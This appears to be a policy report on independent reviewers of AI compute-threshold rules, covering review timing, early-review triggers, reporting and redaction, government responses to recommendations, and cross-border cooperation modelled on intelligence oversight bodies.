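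The July text of the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, would let the Under Secretary of Commerce raise the compute threshold but not lower it. At least every two years, the Under Secretary would have to decide whether an increase is warranted and publish the decision with reasons. The Under Secretary would also have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are usually a reason to lower a threshold. If those advances let dangerous models fall below the 10^26 threshold, the Under Secretary could only decline to raise it, and Congress would have to pass a new law to lower it.

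One argument for this restriction is that officials who can lower a threshold can bring thousands of companies under a law that Congress wrote for a handful, which companies would have good reason to fear. Weil and colleagues count such overreach among the main objections to letting agencies update definitions, along with surprise changes and agencies' lack of expertise. They would address it by limiting what an update may do. A purpose clause could set such a limit without ruling out every reduction in the threshold.

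The bill's timing is harder to defend. An increase couldn't take effect until 180 days after the Under Secretary published the final regulation. Even if publication came on the day a two-year review ended, the old threshold would have been in force for 30 months, and the largest run in the worked example would be about 56 times the threshold. An increase only removes duties, so companies don't need the notice they would need before a new duty applied. The wait would mostly keep them under rules that the Under Secretary had already decided they didn't need.

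The bill would require a verification organisation applying for a licence to explain how its methods will keep up with the technology, and the organisation would lose its licence if those methods became obsolete. Nobody would have a similar duty to act if the compute threshold became obsolete.

Under all three arrangements, a standing reviewer could publish its own estimate of drift before the official review is due. The department or the Commission would still make the decision, but it would have to explain any disagreement with that estimate.

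### Choosing when to review

#### Annual reports

Annual reports are good for comparing one year with the next and for covering duties that nobody is complaining about. They don't have to take 16 months. Hall's report on state threats law came out within a year of the period it covered, with the government's response attached, even though it dealt with an Act that nobody had reviewed before.

The figures can appear much sooner than the analysis. The Home Office published its main tables on the use of terrorism powers in 2024 on 13 March 2025, ten weeks after the year ended and more than a year before Hall could publish his report on them. He calls published statistics the "lifeblood" of his annual work. A compute regulator could publish the number of reports and identity checks within a month of the end of each quarter, using ranges where exact figures would reveal a company's secrets. Journalists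 and legislators could then notice a sudden rise without waiting for the reviewer's report.

Under an illustrative timetable, the reviewer would stop taking evidence on 31 December and send a draft to the regulator by the end of March. Officials would have 20 working days to check it for factual errors and secret material, and the reviewer would publish by the end of May. In the worked example, the largest run would have roughly doubled in size over those five months. If officials needed longer to settle one classified passage, the reviewer could publish the rest. In Britain, the main legal reason for delaying publication is to avoid affecting a criminal trial, which few compute reviews would do.

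#### Notes after an event

The British reviewer also writes shorter reports after particular events. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's *Reports* lists several with dates. Police used their port powers on a traveller, Ernest Moret, at St Pancras station in London on 17 and 18 April 2023, and the reviewer's report came out three months later, on 21 July. A report on whether the law needed reform after pro-Palestinian marches in October and November 2023 came out that November. Other reports took longer. The report on how to classify the violence at Southport, where a man attacked a children's dance class in July 2024, came out in March 2025, and a review of prison separation centres came out about ten months after the attack that prompted it.

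The government can still be slow to respond to a fast report. In the Home Office's *Response to the 2021 annual report* (2024), it accepted the Moret recommendation that police should not use the power for public-order policing. This came seven months after the note, and officials had yet to amend the code of practice, which was to happen "at the next available opportunity". The same letter reported progress on recommendations from the report on 2019.

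Short reports also take the reviewer away from other work. Hall wrote three in the first half of 2025 and found that they limited his practice as a barrister. A compute office would have full-time staff, but one urgent request could still occupy its only training engineer for a month. The reviewer should therefore decide which events deserve a short report. A minister or legislative committee may ask for one, but if either could insist, the government could keep the office busy with harmless questions.

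#### Reviews before a rule expires

An expiry date fixes when the legislature will need evidence, but the reviewer has to stop collecting it some time before then. Suppose a reporting duty expires after three years and the legislature wants six months to debate it. If the reviewer needs five months to write and clear a report, the evidence will cover only the first 25 months. In the worked example, the largest run would become more than four times as large over the remaining 11 months.

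The reviewer can reduce the gap with a short update just before the vote, giving the latest figures and any findings that no longer hold. The update should not reopen every question, because legislators won't read a second full report that arrives a week before a vote. Three years is probably the longest sensible period between renewals of compute rules, but a shorter period would leave little time to learn how the first year went.

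#### Live monitoring

The reviewer could also have a permanent connection to the regulator's system and see each compute report as it arrived. This would reveal a change faster than any other arrangement. But a reviewer watching live cases will be tempted to comment on them, and officials will be tempted to ask for its opinion, so it could end up reviewing its own advice. The connection would also give hackers another way in.

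Monthly totals and the regulator's access logs would provide most of the benefit. Staff could see that reports had doubled, or that officials had begun opening files late at night, without reading a developer's plans for a model it hadn't yet trained. If something looked wrong, they could ask for the files under the ordinary rules.

The best arrangement is probably an annual report, quarterly figures from the regulator, and notes after important events, with an extra review before any expiry date. The notes matter most in this field because the industry will always have changed by the time the annual report is published.

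### Triggers for an early review

If the decision to write a note depends entirely on the reviewer's judgement, a cautious reviewer may wait too long, and a government may ask why the reviewer wrote about one event and not another. Published triggers can help with both problems. The triggers below are suggestions, and none comes from existing law.

| Trigger | What it may reveal | Likely false alarm |
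|---|---|---|
| The number of companies filing reports has doubled since the last review and risen by at least five | Growth has brought in developers the legislature didn't have in mind | One company has begun to file through several subsidiaries |
| The largest reported run passes ten times the threshold | The threshold no longer separates the frontier from the rest | One developer has made an unusually large run that others won't repeat |
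| A model below the threshold matches the test results of models that were above it when the law began | Better methods have let capable models escape the duty | The developer trained the model on the test questions |
| The regulator changes the threshold, the counting method or the types of company covered | New companies or customers have duties | The change corrects a drafting mistake |
| The regulator sends records to an agency for the first time, or first uses an emergency power | Officials may be using the law for a new purpose | A court ordered the regulator to hand over one file |

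A trigger should require the reviewer to look at the event but leave it free to find no problem. Within two weeks, the reviewer would publicly state in a sentence or two whether it would investigate and why. If it investigated, it would aim to publish a note within four months of the event. The deadline should be shorter when the public has only a limited time to respond. Commerce allowed 60 days for comments on its November 2026 remote-access rule, so a note on that rule would have had to appear within about six weeks to help commenters.

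The trigger based on the largest run is the most predictable. If the largest run starts at the threshold and grows fivefold a year, it will reach ten times the threshold after about 17 months, so the office could plan for it. The trigger based on test results is far less reliable. If a public testing institute examined 40 models below the threshold each year and 5 per cent of them wrongly appeared to match the older models, the office would get about two false alarms a year. If each took 20 days to investigate, the training engineer would spend nearly a fifth of the working year on them.

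Requiring a second, independent test would reduce this to one false alarm in ten years, since only 5 per cent of the models that wrongly passed the first test would also pass the second. That assumes the two tests' errors are unrelated. If a developer's training data included the questions from both, the second test would repeat the error. The institute should keep the second set of questions private, and the reviewer should check how the developer trained the model before reporting that it had escaped the threshold.

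False alarms also cause problems outside the office. A company that reads about an early review may delay a training run or hire lawyers in case the rules change, even if the reviewer later finds nothing wrong. Legislators who receive several notes about false alarms may ignore the next note. The office should publish how many triggers led to an investigation and how many investigations led to a recommendation, and drop any trigger that has produced only false alarms for two or three years.

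#### Keeping the rules stable

Raising the threshold automatically by fivefold each year, in line with Epoch's estimate, might be simpler than a review, but the law could end up covering nobody if the estimate is too high. For example, if the threshold and the largest run both started at 10^26 and the largest run grew only threefold a year, after two years the threshold would be 2.5 × 10^27 and the largest run would be 9 × 10^26. Tying the threshold to the actual largest run would avoid that error, but a company planning a run would then need to know the size of its competitor's run, which is usually secret.

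A trigger should therefore start a review, which may lead to a recommendation, but the threshold should stay the same until the regulator or legislature has decided. An increase can take effect at once, but a decrease needs more care because a large training run takes months to plan. Suppose a developer starts a run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP under a 10^26 threshold, and the regulator lowers the threshold to 5 × 10^25 halfway through. The developer would then have duties for a run it had designed to be exempt, and might lack the records to comply. A fair rule would apply the lower threshold only to runs that start at least 180 days after the regulator announces it.

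The regulator can also correct some errors without moving the threshold. Weil and colleagues suggest exempting a model that has been in use for months without adding to a particular risk, or that people have stopped using. These exemptions could relieve a developer whose model was at the frontier two years ago and is now ordinary, without changing the duty to report new runs. The reviewer would need to check who received exemptions, since a company with good lawyers could obtain one long before a smaller competitor knew it could apply.

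## Reporting to legislatures and securing a response

A report finished on time can still reach legislators months late if a minister controls when they receive it. Legislators may then hold no hearing, and the government may never reply. British, Australian and American law handle these stages differently, so the drafters of a compute statute have several models to choose from.

### From draft to publication

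The first outsiders to read a draft are usually the officials it criticises. They check it for factual errors and secrets, and they can delay it by responding slowly. The United States has a good rule to limit this delay. Under section 718 of title 31 of the U.S. Code, an agency normally has at most 30 days to comment on a draft from the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The agency gets more time only if it shows that the extension is necessary and likely to make the report more accurate, and the GAO can publish without the agency's comments. The British and Australian statutes set no time limit for this review.

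Officials can only suggest edits to a reviewer's report unless the law lets someone remove text. Section 36 of the *Terrorism Act 2006* requires the Home Secretary to lay the terrorism reviewer's report before Parliament and gives no power to cut it. The *National Security Act 2023*, which covers the reviewer of state threats law, lets the Home Secretary remove material after consulting the reviewer. The minister must believe that publishing the material would be against the public interest or would harm national security, crime prevention, the country's economic well-being or the work of a public authority under review. In Australia, under the Monitor's Act as published by the Federal Register of Legislation (2021), the Monitor decides what to leave out. The Monitor may ask ministers what is sensitive, but writes both the full report and the declassified version.

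| | UK terrorism reviewer | UK state threats reviewer | Australian Monitor | US GAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Home Secretary | Home Secretary | Usually the Attorney-General | Congress |
| Who can cut the public version | Nobody, under section 36 | Home Secretary, who must state whether anything was cut | The Monitor | The GAO, but agencies decide what is classified |
| Time limit for publication | None in days | None | 15 sitting days in the 2021 text; 30 days for the October 2026 report | The committee that asked for it can hold it for up to 30 days |
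| Duty to reply | None | None | None in the 2021 text | Agency must reply within 180 days |

The British power to cut passages from a report would be dangerous in a compute statute. A minister who hoped to attract data centres could argue that a finding about one developer's evasion would damage the economy, and the statement to Parliament need not give the reason for a cut or its length. A better clause would limit cuts to named kinds of secret and require the minister to publish how many passages were removed and on what grounds. Department of Justice Canada's *National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians Act* (2017) is a partial precedent. It requires a committee of Canadian legislators to report each year how many times ministers blocked its reviews or refused to give it information.

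A deadline counted in sitting days can span a much longer period on the calendar. On 20 December 2012, Bret Walker, Australia's first Monitor, made his recommendations on control orders, which restrict terrorism suspects who have not been convicted. The Attorney-General tabled the report almost five months later, on 14 May 2013 (Dreyfus 2013). A later report on the use of secret information in court reached parliament within about five weeks. The Monitor finished it on 30 October 2023 (INSLM, *NSI Act*), and Dreyfus announced on 1 December that it was before parliament (Dreyfus 2023, *Tabling of the INSLM's Review*). The review of Australia's encryption law came out in ten days because the parliamentary committee that asked for it also published it.

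A compute statute should therefore set deadlines in calendar days and have the reviewer send the report to the minister and the legislature's presiding officers on the same day. If nobody has tabled the report after 15 days, the reviewer should be free to publish it. The law would then need to protect the reviewer from defamation claims, since a developer might sue over a finding published outside parliament. The Australian Act already prevents anyone from suing the Monitor for work done in good faith.

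### Dividing the report between readers

Legislatures already split documents into public and secret parts. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) has a classified annex, while the public text gives the government's total request for the National Intelligence Program, $81.9 billion. Voters can see roughly how much intelligence costs without learning what any one agency is building.

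A compute reviewer's report would need two annexes, one for confidential commercial information and one for classified intelligence. Members of a technology committee could read a developer's cluster size under a duty of confidence, but most would lack clearance for an intelligence report. If the reviewer put both in a single classified annex, those members would lose access to commercial information they could lawfully see.

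Companies will want to keep almost everything in the confidential annex. While the regulator checks the draft, the reviewer could send each company only the passages about it and ask what harm publishing each one would cause. The size of a cluster may be a valuable secret now but widely known within two years, so the reviewer should set a release date for that passage. Customers' names should stay out of the public text permanently, because customers have a claim to privacy too. The public text can still say how many customers were hospitals, banks or AI developers.

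Suppose a statute requires developers to report any cluster faster than 10^20 operations per second, and counts each site separately. Company C, one of four developers covered by the statute, has 70,000 chips at one site and 60,000 at another. Each chip performs 10^15 operations per second, so each site is below the threshold. But a fast link lets one training run use both sites, at a combined 1.3 × 10^20 operations per second. The company also rents part of the second site to a customer whose owner looks suspicious. The reviewer might write the finding in three ways.

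For the public:

> Because the law counts each site separately, at least one developer lawfully filed no report for two linked sites that together exceed the threshold. The regulator should count linked sites as one cluster. The commercial annex gives the scale of the problem, and a classified annex covers a related security matter.

For the committee, in the commercial annex:

> One of the four developers runs two linked sites whose combined speed is about 30 per cent above the threshold. The regulator learned of the link in March and decided that it had no power to ask for a report. Two other developers plan similar sites.

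For cleared readers:

> Company C rents 8,000 chips at its second site to a customer that an intelligence agency links to a foreign weapons programme. No cluster report existed to prompt a check, so the regulator had not seen the agency's assessment when it decided to take no action.

All three versions support the same recommendation, and someone who reads only the first can follow the argument for it. The committee doesn't need the company's name to fix the definition. If it wants to question developers about linked sites, it can invite all four.

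Walker handled the secret parts of his 2012 report well, according to *The Independent National Security Legislation Monitor's First Term* (Blackbourn, 2016). He said he had read the grounds for every questioning warrant and the resulting transcripts, and he explained why the details belonged in a classified appendix. He also disclosed how many control orders the police had considered seeking. Until then, the public had known only how many the courts had issued.

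#### When a total identifies one company

A published total can reveal one company's confidential information even when it covers four companies. Suppose the four report training runs of 6, 2, 0.3 and 0.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the reviewer publishes the total, 8.5 × 10^26. The second-largest developer can subtract its own 2 × 10^26 and learn that its main rival used at most 6.5 × 10^26, which is only about 8 per cent above the true figure of 6 × 10^26.

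Statistical offices have a test for this, called the *p* per cent rule. They withhold a total *T* if

*T* − *x*₁ − *x*₂ < (*p* ÷ 100) × *x*₁

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the largest and second-largest contributions. The left side is what the smaller companies add, which is all that hides the largest from the second-largest. With *p* set at 10, the left side is 0.5 × 10^26 and the right side is 0.6 × 10^26, so the reviewer should withhold the total and publish a range, such as 5 × 10^26 to 2 × 10^27.

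Totals published at different times can also reveal a single company's figure. Suppose the total for nine months is 8.5 × 10^26, the total for the year is 11 × 10^26, and only one developer is publicly known to have finished a run in the last quarter. Subtracting the first total from the second shows that its run took 2.5 × 10^26. The statistician should check each new figure against every earlier one before publication.

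### Which committee should receive the report

A technology or commerce committee understands the industry but usually lacks access to intelligence. An intelligence committee has that access, but it may have little interest in how many hours a hospital spends on a provider's form, and it does much of its work in private.

Britain has had this dispute over the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which lets ministers block takeovers or impose conditions on them on national security grounds. A takeover file can contain both a confidential bid and an intelligence assessment of the bidder, as a compute file might. While the bill was before Parliament, the Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC), whose members can read classified material, wanted to oversee the unit that would examine takeovers. The House of Lords voted to make ministers report to the ISC. The government had the amendment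 removed, arguing that scrutiny belonged to the House of Commons business committee, which already covered the department responsible. The ISC objected that a committee without routine access to intelligence couldn't judge decisions that depended on it.

In 2022 the government agreed a memorandum of understanding with the business committee on access to sensitive information. The unit moved to the Cabinet Office the following year, but the business committee continued to scrutinise it. A memorandum is quicker to write than a statute and easier to adapt, but it isn't law, so the committee has little recourse if the department withholds a file. Part of the ISC's remit also depends on a memorandum, which it can't change without the Prime Minister's agreement.

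In December 2025 the Intelligence and Security Committee (2025) welcomed the "first signs of action" on what it called the long-standing inadequacy of its governance, resources and remit. It is unclear whether the committee has since gained oversight of the investment unit. However, it has been running an inquiry into cloud technologies, so British legislators with clearance are already examining part of what compute rules cover.

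A committee without security clearance can still test claims that rest on secret material if it can ask a reviewer who has access to that material. *The Independent Review of UK Terrorism Law* gives an example from 2012, when the government wanted judges in some civil cases to consider evidence that the other side couldn't see. Parliament's human rights committee could not test the claim that such cases existed, so it asked Anderson, the reviewer at the time. He answered publicly that he had not been told enough to reach a view. The government then gave him full access to seven cases, and he concluded that the procedure was preferable in a small category of cases. But he also advised that judges should decide when to use it, and Parliament amended the law accordingly. In the debates, 31 members of the two Houses referred to his evidence 87 times.

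For compute rules, it is probably best to make the technology or commerce committee responsible for the report and give the classified annex to the intelligence committee. The law should name the lead committee, because otherwise each may leave the work to another. This is a particular danger in the United States, where the FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, while export controls belong to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee. The law could require the lead committee to hold a public hearing within 30 days, with the reviewer testifying first and the head of the regulator second. If the chair refused, the senior opposition member should be able to call the hearing.

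The committee's work continues after the government replies. In June 2026 the chair of Parliament's committee on national security strategy asked ministers to clarify their response to one of its reports. Jarvis (2026), the security minister, answered nine weeks later. A reviewer could tell the committee where ministers have avoided the question.

### What becomes of recommendations

In the most detailed study of a security-law reviewer's recommendations, Blackbourn counted 82 in Walker's four reports between 2011 and 2014. The government responded to none of them while Walker was in office, and had responded to only 20 by 2016.

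The government also acted selectively on Walker's recommendations. He made nine about the warrants that let Australia's domestic intelligence agency question people about terrorism. Three would have made the warrants more effective, and Parliament enacted two of them. Six would have strengthened safeguards, and Parliament enacted one. These are small numbers, but Blackbourn found a similar preference for powers over safeguards elsewhere. Walker advised repealing control orders, which he thought had not made Australia appreciably safer, and keeping something like them only for dangerous people who had served sentences for terrorism. Two years later the government extended the existing orders and made them available against people convicted of terrorism offences. The Attorney-General then told parliament that this addressed Walker's recommendation.

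Walker also left himself open to misreading. He had proposed letting a minister take citizenship from dual nationals in some circumstances. When Prime Minister Tony Abbott cited this to support a power that required no criminal conviction, Walker protested that he had meant it to apply only after a trial. Blackbourn judged that the wording supported Abbott's reading, because the recommendation didn't mention a conviction. A compute reviewer who wants a higher threshold only if the regulator also adopts capability tests should state that condition in the same sentence as the recommendation.

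Britain's figures look much better. In the Home Office's *The Government Response to the Annual Report* (2025), the Home Secretary accepted seven of Hall's ten recommendations on terrorism law in 2023, partly accepted two and rejected one. But the seven vary greatly in what they require. One was for her to meet the Chancellor and the Foreign Secretary to discuss humanitarian aid. She promised to help start collecting data for statistics on two police powers, but called publication "the aspiration". She also agreed to include a recommendation about generative AI in the government's wider plans for AI legislation, without giving a date.

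A government can accept a recommendation years before it changes the law. Two recommendations from Hall's report on 2021, published in March 2023, were still in a bill in December 2025. But officials had already made a change he proposed to an information note in his next report, because it didn't need Parliament's approval. A compute reviewer should publish a running list of recommendations, with separate dates for when each was accepted, when the rgules changed and when the new rule was first used. If a regulator agrees in June to count linked sites together, amends its rule the following March and receives the first combined report that September, legislators can see from the list that the reform took 15 months.

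Some replies leave it unclear whether the government has even accepted a recommendation. Hall's first annual report on state threats law made three recommendations, on statistics, visits to people in custody and the right to protest near protected sites. In the Home Office's *Government response to the report of the Independent Reviewer* (2025), a letter, the minister called them "well considered" but did not clearly accept any. The letter is dated 16 December 2025, the same day as the ministerial statement *Report of the Independent Reviewer of State Threats Legislation*, which promised a formal response "in due course", so it is uncertain whether the government regarded the letter as its final answer.

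Events can suddenly revive a recommendation. In an earlier report, from May 2025, Hall proposed a new power against organisations backed by foreign states, and the government committed to introducing it. In UK Government's *National Security (State Threats) Bill* (2026), a letter to a House of Lords committee, ministers linked the resulting bill both to the gap he had identified and to arson attacks on Jewish targets in north London. By then they were asking Parliament to pass it on a shortened timetable. Similarly, in 2014 the government adopted Anderson's proposals on restricting terrorism suspects only after the threat level had risen. His 12 recommendations on procedures for freezing assets attracted little attention, and the Treasury promptly carried out every one. A compute reviewer's recommendations on counting methods will probably be adopted much sooner than any on the threshold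 itself.

Anderson warns against judging a reviewer by the number of recommendations accepted. He made some as long-term hopes and others expecting ministers to refuse, and officials sometimes do more in private than they admit. A reviewer who wanted to score well on this measure could also recommend only what the regulator already planned to do.

### Making the government answer

British ministers have no legal duty to reply to the terrorism reviewer, but by 2016 they had replied to every report. Some replies did little more than "note" a recommendation or promise to keep it under review, and the reply to Anderson's September 2015 report took 14 months, according to the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation. In Australia, Senator Penny Wright proposed a duty to reply within six months, but a Senate committee rejected her bill. Renwick asked for a 12-month limit in the *Independent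 National Security Legislation Monitor Annual Report 2018-2019*. The version of the Monitor's Act in force since December 2025, on the Federal Register of Legislation, has new sections on special reports and on presenting them to parliament, but no section heading mentions a duty to reply.

In the United States, section 720 of title 31 requires the head of an agency to tell Congress and the GAO within 180 days what the agency has done, or plans to do, about each recommendation. Even that is slow for compute rules. If the largest training run grows fivefold a year, it would more than double in 180 days, and under Renwick's limit it would be five times as large by the time ministers answered. A three-month deadline would be better, because the largest run would grow by only about half in that time. Officials will already have seen the draft, so they won't be starting from nothing.

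A government can meet a deadline with an empty reply, so the law should also require it to accept or reject each recommendation, in whole or in part, and to give a date for action or a reason for refusing. For example, Hall wanted ministers to stop imposing certain restrictions on terrorism suspects until legal aid was in place. In a December 2025 reply, the Home Secretary refused because the restrictions had to be available when the police needed them, but promised a review of earlier legal aid decisions. Hall could dispute that reason, and a committee could ask to see the review.

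A legislature can go further by providing that a law will lapse unless legislators debate a review of it. Britain did this in the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, which required a committee of senior politicians to review the Act. Any provision the committee named would lapse after six months unless both Houses had debated its report. The Privy Counsellor Review Committee's *Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 Review* (2003) named the whole Act. Both Houses debated the report and the Act stayed in force, including a power to detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely that the committee had urged the government to replace. Ministers replaced that power only after the country's highest court ruled against it at the end of 2004.

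Making a compute reporting duty lapse unless the legislature debates the review could also backfire. A government that disliked the duty could end it by refusing to schedule the debate, without asking legislators to vote for repeal. The provision that lapses should instead be one the government wants to keep, such as its power to share compute reports with other agencies. Developers would still have to file reports, but officials couldn't share them until the legislature had considered the review.

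None of this obliges the government to follow the reviewer's recommendations. Some of Walker's own recommendations show the danger of making them binding, although his experience may make that look attractive. He wanted to remove a rule that let the intelligence agency seek a questioning warrant only as a last resort. If his advice had been binding, one unelected lawyer could have widened a coercive power without a vote. He also wanted to repeal control orders, which had been used only twice when he reviewed them. The authorities obtained four more after he left, as the conflicts in Syria and Iraq changed the threat. He may still have been right to want them repealed, but elected politicians should take responsibility for that judgement.

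If the advice were binding, developers would also lobby the reviewer to move the threshold, as they now lobby the regulator, and ministers would take more care to appoint someone who agreed with them. In the United States, binding advice would bring back the constitutional problem of an adviser who executes the law. The reviewer can speak freely about a bad threshold partly because somebody else decides whether to change it.

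## Coordinating reviewers across jurisdictions

A reviewer reports to one legislature, but a single training run can involve companies, data centres and customers in several countries. No country has a standing reviewer of compute rules yet. The example below shows how much of a run each reviewer could see if every country involved had one.

### One training run in four places

Suppose a developer in California trains a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP on chips it rents from an American cloud provider. Pretraining on text uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP at a site in Canada, and reinforcement learning uses the other 2 × 10^25 at a site in Malaysia. The developer has never trained a larger model, and it sells this one in the EU. For simplicity, suppose also that neither Canada nor Malaysia has its own reporting duty.

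The EU's duties apply in full. The European Commission counts a model that can generate language as general-purpose once its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP, so the developer must document how it built the model. The run's compute is also five times the 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk, so the developer must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce those risks. The trade news site PPC Land reports that the notice must include the compute estimate and the method behind it, and that it can fall due before the run starts, because developers allocate chips in advance and can forecast the total.

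California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26 operations, twice the size of this run, so neither state would receive anything. Commerce's remote-access rule doesn't require a licence for an American customer, although the provider should know who that customer is.

| Place | Duty triggered by this run | Records held there | What a reviewer there could not see alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Notify the Commission; assess and reduce risks | The notice and officials' notes on it | The invoices and training logs behind the total |
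| California | None | The developer's training logs | The notice in Brussels |
| US federal government | No compute report and no licence | The provider's invoices and customer file | The total the developer reported, and how it counted |
| Canada | None (assumed) | Power and machine records for 3 × 10^25 | The work in Malaysia |
| Malaysia | None (assumed) | Power and machine records for 2 × 10^25 | The work in Canada |

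Suppose the developer had booked only the Canadian chips when it notified the Commission, and reported a total of 3 × 10^25. It added the reinforcement learning months later, and nobody updated the notice. The EU's reviewer would find records that looked in order but gave a total 40 per cent too low. Malaysia's reviewer might learn that thousands of chips had been in use for weeks, but not which model they were training. The provider's invoices cover both sites, but a reviewer in Washington would have no reason to ask for them, because no American rule in force requires the total.

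The error wouldn't change the developer's duties in the EU, since both figures are above the threshold, but it would mislead anyone using the notices to study how training is changing. California also has an interest in the EU's files, because they would show how many Californian developers have models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, a range that California's law doesn't cover.

### How intelligence overseers met the same problem

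Intelligence services exchange data about suspects every day, while the bodies that oversee them have national mandates. As a result, a national body can check whether its own service received information lawfully, but often can't find out whether the foreign service collected it lawfully, according to the Dutch overseer, the CTIVD (quoted in the EU Fundamental Rights Agency's *Surveillance by intelligence services*, 2017).

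Overseers from Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland tried to work around this limit. Each investigated how its own country's services exchanged data on foreign terrorist fighters, at roughly the same time and under its own law. They met regularly to compare methods, legal interpretations and conclusions, but exchanged no classified information. Their joint statement, *Strengthening oversight of international data exchange between intelligence and security services* (2018), reports that none of them had an explicit legal basis for exchanging data with another overseer. Sometimes all five knew the content of an agreement between their services and still couldn't discuss it. Information that was public in one country could be confidential in another.

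If each country's overseer thoroughly examines its own side of an exchange, the two reviews together cover the whole, so the overseers did not claim that every border creates a gap. A gap appears when one side's review is weak or when mandates leave somebody out. For example, some overseers could review only data about their own nationals or residents. Compute reviewers' mandates could have the same flaw. If Canada's reviewer could look only at Canadian customers and Malaysia's only at Malaysian ones, neither could review the Californian developer's run.

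The five bodies proposed that overseers should at least be able to discuss the agreements between the services they oversee. As a next step, they proposed letting overseers share information that the services had already shared with each other, since it had already crossed the border. They wanted both changes to stay within national law.

#### The European working group

The project led to a permanent group. Oversight bodies from six countries, by then including Britain's, adopted a charter in December 2019, according to *International cooperation between oversight bodies*, a page by the Belgian overseer Committee R/I. Two Swedish bodies joined the group in October 2022, and Canada's joined in November 2025.

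The charter that the Intelligence Oversight Working Group (2025) signed in November of that year covers nine bodies in eight countries. Their chairs meet once a year and their staff twice, and whoever hosts a meeting also serves as secretariat. The group can take on joint projects if the chairs approve a proposal with goals, methods and a timetable. Under the charter, which isn't legally binding, members promise to share information within the limits of national law, but agreements between the intelligence services can restrict sharing further.

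#### The Five Eyes council

Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States share intelligence closely under an arrangement called the Five Eyes. Their oversight bodies meet as the Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council. An earlier charter of the council, which was also non-binding, contains much the same restriction on sharing as the European group's, even though the council's members have security clearances and hold some sessions in classified settings. What they may share can depend on what the intelligence agencies have agreed (Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council, 2024).

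The Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community's *2024 Annual Meeting of the Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council* (2025) reports that in November 2024 the council's members judged inspecting agencies together across borders "currently infeasible". They instead supported coordinated inspections, in which each body inspects its own agencies and shares the outcome. They also agreed to exchange inspection plans each year where possible, and set up six working networks on subjects such as law, technology and inspections.

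The Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council has since made a little more progress. It reported that at its October 2025 meeting in London, British and Australian overseers presented a case study on a matter of shared interest and examined which laws let them share information abroad. Members also revised the charter so that the secretariat, which had been in Washington, rotates among them. The next meeting was due in Wellington in December 2026.

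Both networks therefore exchange methods, legal analysis, training and plans fairly freely. Neither has published an example of members exchanging operational secrets, such as who a service was watching or what a foreign partner told it. Members may exchange some secrets in private, but both charters make this depend on agreements the overseers didn't write.

### Why originator control blocks exchange

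The main obstacle is originator control, also called the third-party rule. A country that receives secret information may not pass it on without the supplying country's consent. Kartalova (2024), in *Trust and the Exchange of EU Classified Information*, explains that the supplier can refuse without giving reasons, and that nobody can appeal. Intelligence services also hesitate to ask for consent, because asking may suggest that something has gone wrong.

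Originator control protects sources, and countries would share less without it. But the Fundamental Rights Agency found in *Surveillance by intelligence services* that services also use it to keep overseers away from anything involving international cooperation. For example, the group of European and national parliamentarians that scrutinises Europol, the EU's police agency, can see classified information only if the originator has agreed in writing beforehand. Kartalova accepts originator control in general but objects to this absolute version, noting that Frontex, the EU's border agency, has a similar scrutiny arrangement without it.

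Originator control can stop a reviewer from reading foreign material in its own government's files, or from discussing that material with a foreign counterpart once it has read it. The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 19 May 2020* (2020) addresses the first problem. The court described originator control as an administrative practice based on agreements between services, not binding law, so the government could influence how it worked. Germany had to keep its existing promises, but in future it had to design its overseers and change its agreements so that foreign services no longer regarded those overseers as third parties. The court cited British overseers' full access as evidence that this was possible.

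The German Federal Constitutional Court wanted qualifying overseers to be strictly bound to secrecy and separate from parliament and its political channels. The separation requirement is a problem for a US reviewer based in the GAO, which works for Congress. A foreign government might treat the GAO as a third party even if it kept secrets well. Congress could let the reviewer report findings based on foreign material without handing over the material, but some partners might still refuse to share it. This is a drawback of basing the reviewer in the GAO, though it would probably affect only a small share of the reviewer's files.

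Compute regulators have an advantage over intelligence services here, because they have few old agreements to renegotiate. Suppose Commerce and the Commission agree to exchange information about large training runs. They could include a clause like this one, which is only an illustration:

> Each party's reviewer may read any record exchanged under this agreement and may discuss it with the other party's reviewer. Neither reviewer is a third party.

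Many compute records also come from companies rather than foreign intelligence services. If the Californian developer is willing, it can send its working papers to reviewers in Brussels and Washington itself, so neither government has to release anything. A developer that files in several places might prefer this to answering the same questions twice. But the reviewers would depend on the developer's goodwill and see only what it chose to send.

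### Four levels of cooperation

Each of the four levels below reveals more than the one before. "Possible now" means a reviewer could do it under existing law if a legislature created the office with ordinary powers to choose its subjects and publish.

| Level | What the reviewers exchange | Legal basis needed | Possible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common definitions and statistics | Counting rules and published figures | Power to publish | Yes |
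| Parallel reviews of one question | Plans, methods and public findings | A mandate in each country that covers the question | Yes |
| Exchange of confidential findings | Drafts or facts from files | A statutory gateway in each country, and the originator's consent where foreign secrets are involved | Only in narrow cases, such as company consent |
| Joint inspection | Access to the same records, on site | A law or treaty admitting foreign staff, with clearance and confidentiality rules | No |

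#### Common definitions and statistics

Suppose Canada and Malaysia later require data-centre operators to report runs above 10^25 FLOP on their territory. The developer's run would produce three reports: 5 × 10^25 FLOP in the EU, 3 × 10^25 in Canada and 2 × 10^25 in Malaysia. Anyone adding the published figures would get 10^26 FLOP, twice the real total, and might conclude that there had been three large runs.

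Reviewers in different countries could agree to separate compute by developer from compute by location in every published table. They could also agree on size bands, such as 10^25 to 3 × 10^25, and publish how many models fall into each. Countries don't need the same threshold, or even the same rule for counting synthetic data, as long as each publishes its rule and an estimate of the difference it makes.

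#### Parallel reviews

The European project on terrorist fighters is a good model for a parallel review. Reviewers in the EU, the United States and Canada might all ask how regulators treat compute that a developer adds after its first notice. They would agree on a list of questions, look at their own governments' files, publish separately and then write a joint statement.

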